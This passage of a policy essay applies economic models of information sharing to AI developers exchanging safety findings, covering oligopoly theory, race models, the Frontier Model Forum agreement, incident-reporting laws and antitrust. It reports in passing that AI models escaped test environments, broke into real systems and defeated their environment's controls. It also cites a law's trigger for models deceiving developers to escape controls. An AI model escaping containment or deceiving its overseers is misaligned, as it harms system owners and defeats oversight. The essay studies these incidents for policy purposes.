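where ε is the effect of a rival's output on a firm's price and δ is the effect of the firm's own output. The limit is 2/3 for two firms and 1/3 for five. For identical products the ratio is 1, so pooling never raises profits. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, found that it can if production costs rise steeply enough with output.

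These results assume that firms choose a policy before they learn anything. If A could prove the state of demand after seeing it, it would disclose weak demand, because that raises its profit from 1 to 4. B would then take silence to mean that demand was strong, and A would earn 20 on average, compared with 25 if it could commit to secrecy. This is the unravelling described in the previous section.

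AI developers seem to compete in both ways, since they commit to computing capacity long in advance and set prices later. Rivals learn about their own prospects from a warning about a shared flaw, and the effect of sharing that kind of information depends on the form of competition. These models therefore don't show whether a developer would gain or lose by giving such a warning.

### Agreeing to share and then misreporting

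In the cost example, A gains from sharing only if B believes A. Suppose A's unit cost is 12 but A claims that it is 0. B cuts its output to 2, and A produces 2 and earns 4 instead of nothing. B earns 16 instead of the 36 it would have earned if A had told the truth, so B will learn to ignore A's announcements.

Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, showed that firms with costs nobody can verify will always have this temptation. One remedy is to charge for the favourable report. If A has to pay slightly more than 4 to claim a low cost, a high-cost A no longer gains by lying. A low-cost A will still pay, because it earns 64 if B thinks its cost is low and only 36 if B thinks it is high. If the money went to no one, A's average profit would fall from 32 to about 30, which is still above the 25 it earns without sharing. Ziv points out that rivals can pay each other instead, which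 makes honest sharing cost them much less.

Another remedy is to make what a firm learns depend on what it reports. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) gives an example with two firms that each have either a low or a high cost and limited capacity. Each reports privately to a mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report a high cost. A high-cost firm that claims a low cost makes its rival produce less, but loses the chance to learn how much the rival will produce. A low-cost firm always produces at full capacity, so it has no use for that information. If low costs are common enough, both types report honestly, and the firms earn as much as if they could commit to telling the truth.

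Goltsman and Pavlov connect this to the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American refiners that operated from 1928 to 1936. According to Genesove and Mullin's history of the cartel, its rules for collecting and combining data confidentially may have existed partly to keep members honest. Similarly, an evaluator that several AI developers trusted could share combined results only with developers that submitted their own reports. For this to keep the reports truthful, developers would have to value the combined results more than the advantage of a false report.

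### Adding noise and outside information

In *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, Liu and Rahimian (2026) ask whether adding random noise to firms' reports would make firms more willing to share. In their model, firms choose how much to produce, and each has an imperfect estimate of demand. A platform collects estimates from the firms that join, adds noise to each, and combines them with an outside estimate of its own. Only members receive the result. Liu and Rahimian assume that members report honestly, so a firm's only decision about sharing is whether to join.

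Two similar firms will not share if there is no outside estimate, however much noise is added to their reports. With noisier reports, each firm gives away less but also learns less. Suppose demand and each firm's error both have a variance of 1. By Liu and Rahimian's formulas, information adds 0.074 to a firm's expected profit if both firms share without noise, and 0.080 if neither shares.

An outside estimate gives firms a reason to join that does not depend on their rival's report. In this example, that reason is enough if the outside estimate is at least about a fifth as precise as either firm's own, which means an error variance below about 5.2. If it is less precise than that, adding noise to the firms' reports can still make joining worthwhile, because enough noise makes each report almost useless to the rival without reducing the value of the outside estimate.

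Larger groups can sometimes share without either aid, because a firm that leaves loses access to everyone else's estimates. By the same formulas, no firm wants to leave a group of three if the error variance is at most about 0.47 times the variance of demand. This limit rises to about 1.07 for five firms and approaches 1.62 as the group grows.

A stable pool can still make all its members worse off. With five firms and both variances at 1, information is worth 0.0231 to each member and 0.0230 to a firm that leaves on its own, so everyone stays. Without the pool, it would be worth 0.0313 to each firm. Consumers gain more than the firms lose, so a government might want such a pool even though its members would prefer to abolish it.

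Noise also makes the combined estimate less accurate, so the platform should use the least noise that persuades everyone to join. In some cases even that amount leaves society worse off than no sharing at all. Among safety findings, a slightly noisy figure for how often agents escape their test environments would still be useful, but a noisy description of a jailbreak might be worthless. The outside estimate could come from a government institute's own tests, which would give developers a reason to join even if they expected to learn little from each other.

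### When a warning replaces a developer's own work

Security information differs from demand estimates in that it helps a firm prevent losses. Tsoy observes that the incentives behind AI safety can resemble those behind information security. Economists have studied the sharing of security information since the early 2000s, and they disagree about whether it leads firms to spend less on their own protection.

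Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, emphasise that a firm may free-ride on others' information and spend too little on its own security. By contrast, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, find that sharing and spending reinforce each other. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. If one firm invests or shares more, the other's cost of improving its own security falls, so it also does more.

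Sharing can reduce or increase a developer's own safety work, depending on what is shared. Suppose x units of protection are worth 10x − x²/2 to a developer and each unit costs it 4. It buys 6 units. If a rival gives it 2 units, such as repairs for particular flaws, it buys only 4 and ends up with the same total protection. It also has less of its own to share next time. If the rival instead shares a test method that cuts the cost of each unit to 3, the developer buys 7. Sharing methods may therefore do more to encourage developers' own testing than sharing completed repairs.

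Gal-Or and Ghose also find that sharing is worth more when the firms' products are closer substitutes, contrary to the common assumption that close competitors have the most to lose. Better security attracts customers to the industry and weakens price competition, and both effects are stronger for larger firms. Sharing and investment are also higher when firms join one after the other instead of all at once. But to maximise social welfare, a sharing body would still have to offer firms extra incentives.

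These conclusions depend on customers rewarding the industry for sharing, which may not happen if they mainly hear about another incident. The model allows for losses from leaks, and Gal-Or and Ghose describe a security company that cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre. The company claimed in 2003 that CERT had passed the company's findings to potential competitors. Their results are theoretical, so they do not measure how much sharing changed any real organisation's spending.

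### Races in which safety costs speed

The models so far include profits and consumers' gains but leave out the possibility of a disaster that harms everyone. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes that possibility. It models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, but an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presented the same ideas for AI.

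Each competitor i has a capability xᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ. It beats its rival j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / [e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the winner is a matter of luck. When m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and as m grows without limit the better performer always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η measures hostility between the competitors.

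Revealing capabilities gives competitors less reason to cut corners if they discover they are far apart, because the leader is likely to win anyway and the laggard is unlikely to catch up. It gives them more reason if they discover they are close, because a small gain in speed could decide the race.

Both effects are easiest to see when the better performer always wins. With η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, as in one of the published simulations, if capabilities are private, a competitor with capability x chooses a safety level of x/1.9, whatever its rival's capability. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by 0.9, capped at 1.

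| Capabilities | Risk of disaster if private | Risk of disaster if public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.91 | 47% | 90% |
| 1.00 and 0.10 | 47% | 0% |

Averaged over all possible pairs, the two effects almost cancel in this extreme case, and the risk of disaster is about 49% with or without disclosure. In the simulation of less extreme races, disclosure makes a disaster more likely when m is above about 6 and less likely when it is below. When m is lower, a small lead matters less, so even close rivals that know each other's capabilities become much more careful. If capabilities are private, weak competitors keep taking risks because they don't know that they have little chance.

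The safest arrangement in the model is for competitors not to know even their own capabilities, which is never riskier than each knowing only its own. But the model leaves out an important reason for AI developers to test, which is to find dangers they can fix. Capability in the model affects only a competitor's chance of winning, so the result doesn't show that developers should stop testing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with events from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and by 1961 the United States had built 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 publicly demonstrated a close rival's capability and led the United States to speed up its own programme. These cases make it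 plausible that information can either slow a race or speed it up, but we can't use them to judge how decisive a race between AI developers would be.

The model also takes the flow of information as given, so competitors cannot choose whether to disclose. In the table's two cases, both competitors would prefer secrecy when their capabilities are close and openness when they are far apart. A mediator that knew both capabilities could not keep a small gap secret by announcing them only when the gap was large. Its silence would reveal that the gap was small, and that knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

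### Flaws and capability results

In the race model, the harm from disclosure comes entirely from what competitors learn about who is ahead. They often learn little about this from a finding about a shared flaw. When Anthropic told Irregular that a test environment had an open internet connection, Irregular's other customers could use the warning without learning how capable Anthropic's unreleased models were. Competitors would learn much more from a result showing that an unreleased model can carry out a difficult cyberattack, especially if it includes the date, the computing power used and the success rate.

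The difference can outweigh the direct safety benefit of a finding. The two close competitors in the table face a 47% risk of disaster if their capabilities are private. If one reports a flaw and the repair removes a fifth of that risk without changing anything else, the risk falls to about 38%. But if the report also reveals both capabilities, the risk rises to 90%, and the repair would have to remove nearly half of that risk to bring it back to 47%. For the two competitors that are far apart, the same report would make the race safer even if the repair removed no risk.

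Some findings reveal both a flaw and a capability. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect systems that many organisations share, and finding them also showed what the companies' unreleased models could do. Organisations can prepare without the details the companies withheld, but rivals could still infer that the most advanced models could make such discoveries.

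Sharing a capability result may also reveal little if rivals can obtain it themselves. Once a model is on the market, a competitor can run its own tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025. The competitive effect of a report depends on how much it adds to what rivals already know about the developer's position. A developer could often report a flaw in full but delay the capability details until release, or give them only to an evaluator. However, some warnings are useful only with those details, because a rival needs to know the level of capability at which the danger appears to judge whether its own model is close.

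## Existing sharing arrangements and the assumptions of the theorems

The largest AI developers have a standing agreement to share findings about flaws and dangerous capabilities, and several governments now require developers to report serious incidents. These arrangements show which of the theorems' assumptions hold in practice.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum, six companies take part: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) sets out three categories of information:

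- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

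The list has no separate category for incidents. A member could share the flaw that led to an incident, but it is not clear that the list covers the discovery that a model has already broken into somebody's systems.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine purposes, all tied to safety and security. They may, for example, improve their safeguards, design evaluations, look for the same weakness in their own systems, or generate training data to close a known safety gap. These limits should reduce the part of the exposure cost that comes from rivals' gain, though compliance is hard to check. For example, a test of how well a model attacks computer networks also shows a recipient what to train for.

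In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. It planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

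The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public documents about the agreement. None of them includes the agreement's text, the number of findings shared, who shared them, or how soon after discovery they were shared. The Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements in safety, but it names no case in which a member changed something because of another's finding. An industry body has an interest in reporting success and good security reasons to leave out details, so the missing information is weak evidence about whether sharing has worked. The documents mention no payments between members and no penalty for withholding a finding.

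### The agreement as a mechanism

The Forum's members signed the agreement before most of the findings it now covers existed. But the benefits of early signing described above depend on the parties binding themselves in advance to what happens later. The members bound themselves to terms of use, but each still decides whether to share a finding after it knows what the finding is. The participation constraint therefore applies separately to each finding, at the moment when its holder has the most reason to refuse.

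Without payment, a company that considered only its immediate gain would share a finding only if disclosure did it no harm. It might share a jailbreak it had already fixed, or material it was about to publish. The Forum's public examples fit this prediction fairly well. They include collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum's first announcement describes briefings about jailbreak research that Anthropic was publishing and threat reports from OpenAI. But the Forum would probably choose its least sensitive examples for a public document even if members were sharing their worst findings in private.

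Agreed terms can still lead developers to report some findings they would otherwise withhold. Suppose that by reporting a flaw, a developer would gain 2 in goodwill but lose 1 from the risk of leaks and 3 from a rival's commercial use of the details. Without limits on use, the developer has a net loss of 2. If the limits prevent the commercial use, it has a net gain of 1. The terms don't make developers more willing to report a finding when the expected loss comes mainly from lawsuits.

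The incidents of 2026 were an opportunity to use the agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to the Forum, yet the warnings whose routes are known reached them through OpenAI's public announcement or through Irregular, the evaluator they shared. The Forum may have carried other warnings that nobody has disclosed. But sharing through the Forum could not have been enough on its own, because Irregular and Hugging Face each held an essential part of the evidence and neither was among the six companies sharing information.

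### Duties to report incidents

Laws in California, New York and the European Union make disclosure mandatory, but only for certain incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties are due to begin in January 2027. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents involving its most capable models.

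| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
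| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety incidents, broadly as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
| Code of practice (EU) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively after learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

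Most of the 2026 break-ins probably fell outside SB 53. Nobody was injured, and the models in Irregular's tests had mistaken real systems for part of an exercise. OpenAI's case came closer because its models defeated the controls on their test environment, but the law also requires deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. The European code specifically refers to cyberattacks, so a serious break-in by a model is more likely to qualify there. Capability results and jailbreaks that have not yet caused harm trigger none of these duties by themselves.

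The reports go to governments, which need not pass them on to other developers. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary each year from 2027, with the companies' names removed and the incidents grouped together. An annual summary may help legislators, but it would have been far too slow for Anthropic, which began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement.

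Each deadline runs from the time the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never searches its records faces no deadline. Anthropic discovered its January incident only in August, and a duty to report would have given it no extra reason to look. The penalties are also modest. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company that expects a serious incident to drive away customers or lead to a large lawsuit, the fine alone is a weak reason to report.

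### Whether sharing should trigger a report

The Frontier Model Forum argues that joining a sharing arrangement should not subject a company to reporting duties. If it did, companies would share fewer warnings with each other, and regulators would receive few extra reports. The Forum also argues that near misses and early warnings should be reported through voluntary channels, because broad definitions of what must be reported would send regulators too many minor reports.

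The first argument is correct but incomplete. A duty that applied only to findings a developer had shared would penalize sharing. In the illustration above, the developer gained 1 by reporting a flaw to other members, so it would not report the flaw if regulation reduced its payoff by more than 1.

Under all three rules, however, the incident itself triggers the duty to report, so a developer has to report a qualifying incident whether or not it has told its competitors. Sharing matters mainly because it leaves a record. A message to other members on March 1 would show that the developer knew about the incident by that date, and a regulator could use it to prove that a report was late. If the law ignored such messages, a company could warn its competitors, say nothing to the state, and later claim that it had only just understood what had happened.

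The recipient may face a larger problem. Suppose A tells B that models have been escaping from a certain test environment, and B searches its records and finds a reportable incident of its own. B must now report that incident, which it did not have to do before A's warning. A company worried about this could ask its lawyers to screen incoming findings, or put off the search. Exempting A's message from reporting rules would not help B, because B's duty comes from its own incident.

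A further objection is that a private pool serves its members, whose interests can differ from the public's. Six companies that shared incidents only with each other could repair their products while the owners of the affected systems knew nothing. Mandatory reports also give a pool an outside record for checking what members disclose, which voluntary sharing alone does not provide. In the bets on correlated findings, two developers could do well by always reporting that they had found nothing. A regulator that had separately received an incident report could expose them.

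A reasonable compromise would keep the reporting duty for serious incidents and bar regulators from using shared findings as evidence about anything less serious. The Forum's concern about short deadlines is also partly justified. Anthropic had to revise its first explanation of its incidents, and a 72-hour deadline will lead to more explanations that turn out to be wrong. The European code allows for this by calling for a first report with basic facts, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

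### Whether antitrust law prevents sharing

Competitors that agree on what to release, or exchange sensitive information, can break antitrust law. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), Schnabel and Crane argue that this risk is a central reason why American developers do not cooperate more on security. They say existing law presumably allows some sharing but is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting either agency's advice on a particular plan often takes months.

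Their best evidence concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation by Chinese companies, and had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. This is direct evidence that fear of antitrust law prevented a discussion, but the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption. The testimony also concerns joint action against outsiders, which is legally riskier than warning a competitor about a flaw.

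Schnabel and Crane also point to a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Uncertainty persisted, partly because such a statement cannot protect a company from private lawsuits or state law, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Schnabel and Crane had developed a similar proposal for AI through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the present bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

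The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, introduced in July 2026 by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would create two exemptions. One covers companies that exchange information or assistance about listed AI risks. The list includes help with chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. The other covers agreements to delay or limit AI development or release, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

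Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a listed risk. The bill treats a purpose as exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit the use of that information for anything else. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the cooperation if it was likely to increase the risks overall. The exemption for sharing would not cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information.

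*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal on September 15, cited an unnamed source as saying that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill in mid-September, and Bloomberg rated the chances of any AI proposal becoming law in 2026 as slim.

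OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He gave airlines as an example of competitors that help each other with safety. His account weakens the argument that AI companies cannot cooperate on safety without a statute. But he did not describe what the companies had exchanged, and rules that allow talks between executives and their lawyers may still prevent a researcher from sending a warning the same day.

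Much of the opposition has been to an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which is broader than sharing findings. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive had asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* also concerns a proposed exemption of this kind. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

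The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts a similar question about slowing or coordinating releases. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court ruling that rejected professional engineers' defence of a ban on competitive bidding, which was that the ban protected the public. The expert suggested that this ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. If so, a joint delay would be risky under present law even if its motives were good.

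Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This may well be true of sharing findings. Telling a competitor that its test environment has an open internet connection does not raise prices or restrict output. For this kind of warning, prompt guidance from the agencies might achieve most of what a statute would. The case for a statute is stronger when developers want to act together on a finding, by delaying a release or limiting who can use a model.

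### What payments between rivals would mean in law

Most of the positive results in mechanism design depend on payments, which are largely absent from the legal debate. The U.S. Senate bill would protect "assistance", including software, hardware, data, personnel and other resources. Money could arguably count as another resource, but the bill does not name it, and a company relying on this reading would have to defend it in court. The legal risk of a payment would depend on what the payment was for.

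A fee for a finding whose severity a verifier has confirmed resembles a licence fee, and competitors routinely license patents and technical knowledge to each other. A single sum would probably be safer than a charge for each customer the recipient serves. A charge per customer raises the cost of every further sale, which pushes up prices and gives the two companies a way to compete less.

Paying developers to join a delay carries far more legal risk. Drug companies have settled patent disputes by paying makers of generic versions to stay off the market for a time, and the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that such payments can violate antitrust law. A payment to a developer for accepting a joint delay would look much the same to a court, since one competitor would be paying another to hold back a product. The bill's second exemption might protect an agreement to delay, but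 it is uncertain whether it would protect the payment.

The information that a mechanism needs can also cause legal problems. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism requires every developer to report what it would gain or lose from each decision, such as the profit it would lose from a month's delay. That is close to the exchange of cost information that the bill excludes, although a mediator could keep each report from the other companies. Bets on correlated findings require developers to report only their findings, and a fixed price for verified flaws doesn't require them to report costs either. The theorems do not take this legal advantage into account.

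Developers might avoid most of these problems if the money came from a government or a foundation. A public reward for each verified warning would move no money between competitors, and it would supply the subsidy that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem requires. The reward would still have to cover the exposure cost, and if a government funded it, taxpayers would be paying wealthy companies to disclose dangers in their own products.

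### Immunity in place of money

A government can also reward honesty by waiving penalties, as the US government has done in aviation for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

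The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now funds a reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can avoid a fine or licence suspension. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes names before releasing a report, and the FAA's rules bar it from using the reports for enforcement except in cases of accidents and crimes. In a separate programme for companies, an airline can avoid a civil penalty if it discloses its own violation before the FAA discovers it and then corrects the cause.

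Immunity lowers the exposure cost. Because the state gives up a fine, immunity has the same effect on the companies as an outside subsidy. Suppose a developer that disclosed an incident would lose 7 in fines and 3 in damage to its reputation, while a competitor would gain 6. Together the two companies would lose 4 by sharing. With immunity they would gain 3, but the developer itself would still lose 3, so it would not disclose the incident unless the competitor paid it or it had another reason to.

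Reporting is easier for pilots than for AI developers. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly risks a penalty from the regulator, which can waive it, and loses nothing when a pilot at another airline learns from the mistake. Much of the harm a developer risks by reporting comes from customers, competitors and private lawsuits, and a regulator cannot waive it. The airline programme is a closer comparison, but it covers violations of known rules. An unexpected dangerous capability may not violate any rule, so there may be no penalty to waive.

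Developers still risk regulatory action. On September 30, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer under investigation has reason to worry about who might obtain the findings it shares. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law but grants no immunity for what they reveal. Limited immunity for unintentional incidents that a developer reports promptly and repairs would probably lead developers to disclose more findings. It would also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents, which is why the aviation rules exclude deliberate violations and accidents.

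### Access to others' findings in place of money

A pool can reward members with each other's findings and punish a member for withholding by excluding it. In the earlier pool, each member has one finding a year with a severity between 0 and 1, loses that severity by disclosing it to everyone, and gains 0.75 on average from each finding it receives. With six members, each gains an average of 3.75 a year from the other five members' findings and loses an average of 0.5 by disclosing its own, for a net gain of 3.25. If a developer counts each year's gains as worth 10% less than the previous year's, its future membership is worth about 29.

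The worst possible finding costs its holder 1 to disclose. The threat of permanent exclusion is therefore enough to make the holder share it even if the other members would discover a withheld finding only 4% of the time. Repeated dealing can evidently replace large payments under favourable conditions. The threat is much weaker in other cases:

| Exposure cost | Length of exclusion | Chance of discovery needed to make a member share its worst finding |
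|---|---|---|
| Arises once | Permanent | About 3.4% |
| Arises once | One year | About 34% |
| Recurs with each recipient | Permanent | About 44% |
| Recurs with each recipient | One year | No chance is high enough |

These figures use the illustration's invented values and assume that all members share fully in every later year. The threat of exclusion also has to be credible. If a member withheld a finding and the others then discovered a flaw that could help someone make a biological weapon, they would probably warn the offender, because they would want it to repair its model too. A pool could keep urgent warnings open to everyone and exclude offenders only from test methods and routine findings, but offenders would then have less to lose.

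Antitrust law is another obstacle, because the Schiff–Banks exemption for sharing would not permit boycotts. An excluded company could argue that its largest competitors had agreed to withhold information it needed to sell a safe product. Written rules on who may join and why a member may be suspended would help the pool defend itself. The Forum's documents don't describe any suspensions, and the companies can still telephone each other. The agreement therefore gives at most informal support to the idea that access works as a reward.

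### Who could act as the trusted designer

The theorems assume a mediator that receives reports in confidence, knows how each company's gains depend on everyone's findings, and always carries out the announced rules. In some mechanisms it also has to hold money or know how often honest findings agree, and no existing body does all of this.

A clearinghouse is an organisation that collects findings from its members and passes them on under agreed terms. The Forum already does part of this work, with legal and technical systems for exchanging information confidentially. It could do more without handling payments. For example, it could hold sealed findings until every member had submitted its own, and employ experts to confirm the severity of each finding. It could also publish the number of findings it received and the average delay, so that outsiders could judge whether the arrangement was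 working without learning any secrets.

The Forum's weakness as a mediator is that it answers to the companies whose reports it would check. In aviation, the FAA regulates pilots but NASA receives their reports, so the body that hears about a mistake cannot punish it. A clearinghouse for AI would need to be similarly independent of regulators, and also of the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute has an advantage here because it has no licensing powers over the companies and runs its own tests, so it could contribute information that does not depend on the developers' honesty.

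Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety standards body without government oversight, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An expert who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested that a standards organisation could address safety within existing antitrust law, so this one might not need an exemption.

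Common standards would make several mechanisms easier to run. Payments based on later incidents require developers to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, and bets on correlated findings require tests that measure the same thing. Standard tests and log formats would also turn more findings into hard evidence. But a body run by three competitors would be vulnerable to collusion if it acted as the mediator. Three reporting parties are enough for payments that balance, but two of them can gain by agreeing to hide what they find, and they would sit on the same board. They could also set standards that suited their own products and burdened smaller rivals.

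Another candidate is an agreement made at the White House on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's parent company signed a voluntary accord. Each company would have an independent external auditor assess its internal controls and a board committee review the results. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

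The reported steps do not include passing findings to competitors. An auditor with access to a company's records could still confirm which tests it had run, and an auditor shared by two companies could notice a flaw common to both, as Irregular did. The shared auditor would need permission to warn both companies, and they would have to give it before they knew whose flaw a warning would reveal.

### The assumptions compared with practice

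The judgements in the third column are inferences from public evidence. None of the economists named in the table was writing about AI developers.

| Result | Main assumptions | Do developers meet them? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson and Satterthwaite: no mechanism guarantees efficient bargaining without a subsidy | Independent private values that overlap; each side can refuse after learning its own figure; no outside money | Partly. The right to refuse and the lack of a subsidy fit, but findings are often correlated and values interdependent | Forum members choose what to share, and its documents mention no payments; Irregular's customers had a common problem |
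| Akerlof and Samuelson: hidden quality can prevent every deal | Only the holder knows what the finding is worth, and it cannot prove this | Yes for the causes of incidents and for claims of safety; less so for jailbreaks | Anthropic revised its own explanation of its incidents; a recipient can try a jailbreak on its own model |
| Mailath and Postlewaite: large groups rarely agree on worthwhile projects | Every member must consent; independent private gains; a large group | Partly. A joint delay needs consent, but the group is small | Six companies belong to the Forum; the reporting rules above do not compel a joint delay |
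| D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet: early agreement allows efficiency with a balanced budget | Private values; the parties sign before they learn anything and then keep to the agreement | Mostly no. They signed early but did not bind themselves to disclose | The 2025 agreement leaves each disclosure voluntary |
| Jehiel and Moldovanu: no efficient mechanism for findings with several parts | Independent signals, at least one with several parts; interdependent values; payments that depend only on reports | Mostly yes, apart from independence | Anthropic's incidents combined a fault in the test environment, reckless models and harm from publicity |
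| Crémer and McLean, Kosenok and Severinov: correlated signals can make honesty and efficiency possible | A known pattern of correlation; parties that can bear large losses; no collusion; at least three parties if the budget must balance | Correlation exists in some cases; the other conditions are doubtful | A shared evaluator linked several developers' incidents; rare incidents give little data for setting stakes; the companies talk regularly |
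| Mezzetti, Bergemann and colleagues: payments after the outcome can restore efficiency | Someone can measure the outcome, and the parties can pay each other later | Partly. Log searches produce measurable results, but avoided catastrophes do not | Anthropic found three incidents within about a day of starting its search; the Forum's documents mention no later payments |
| Grossman and Milgrom: silence leads to full disclosure | Holders can prove good news; readers know that evidence exists and treat silence as bad news | Rarely | Developers cannot prove that a dangerous capability is absent, and outsiders often do not know which tests they have run |
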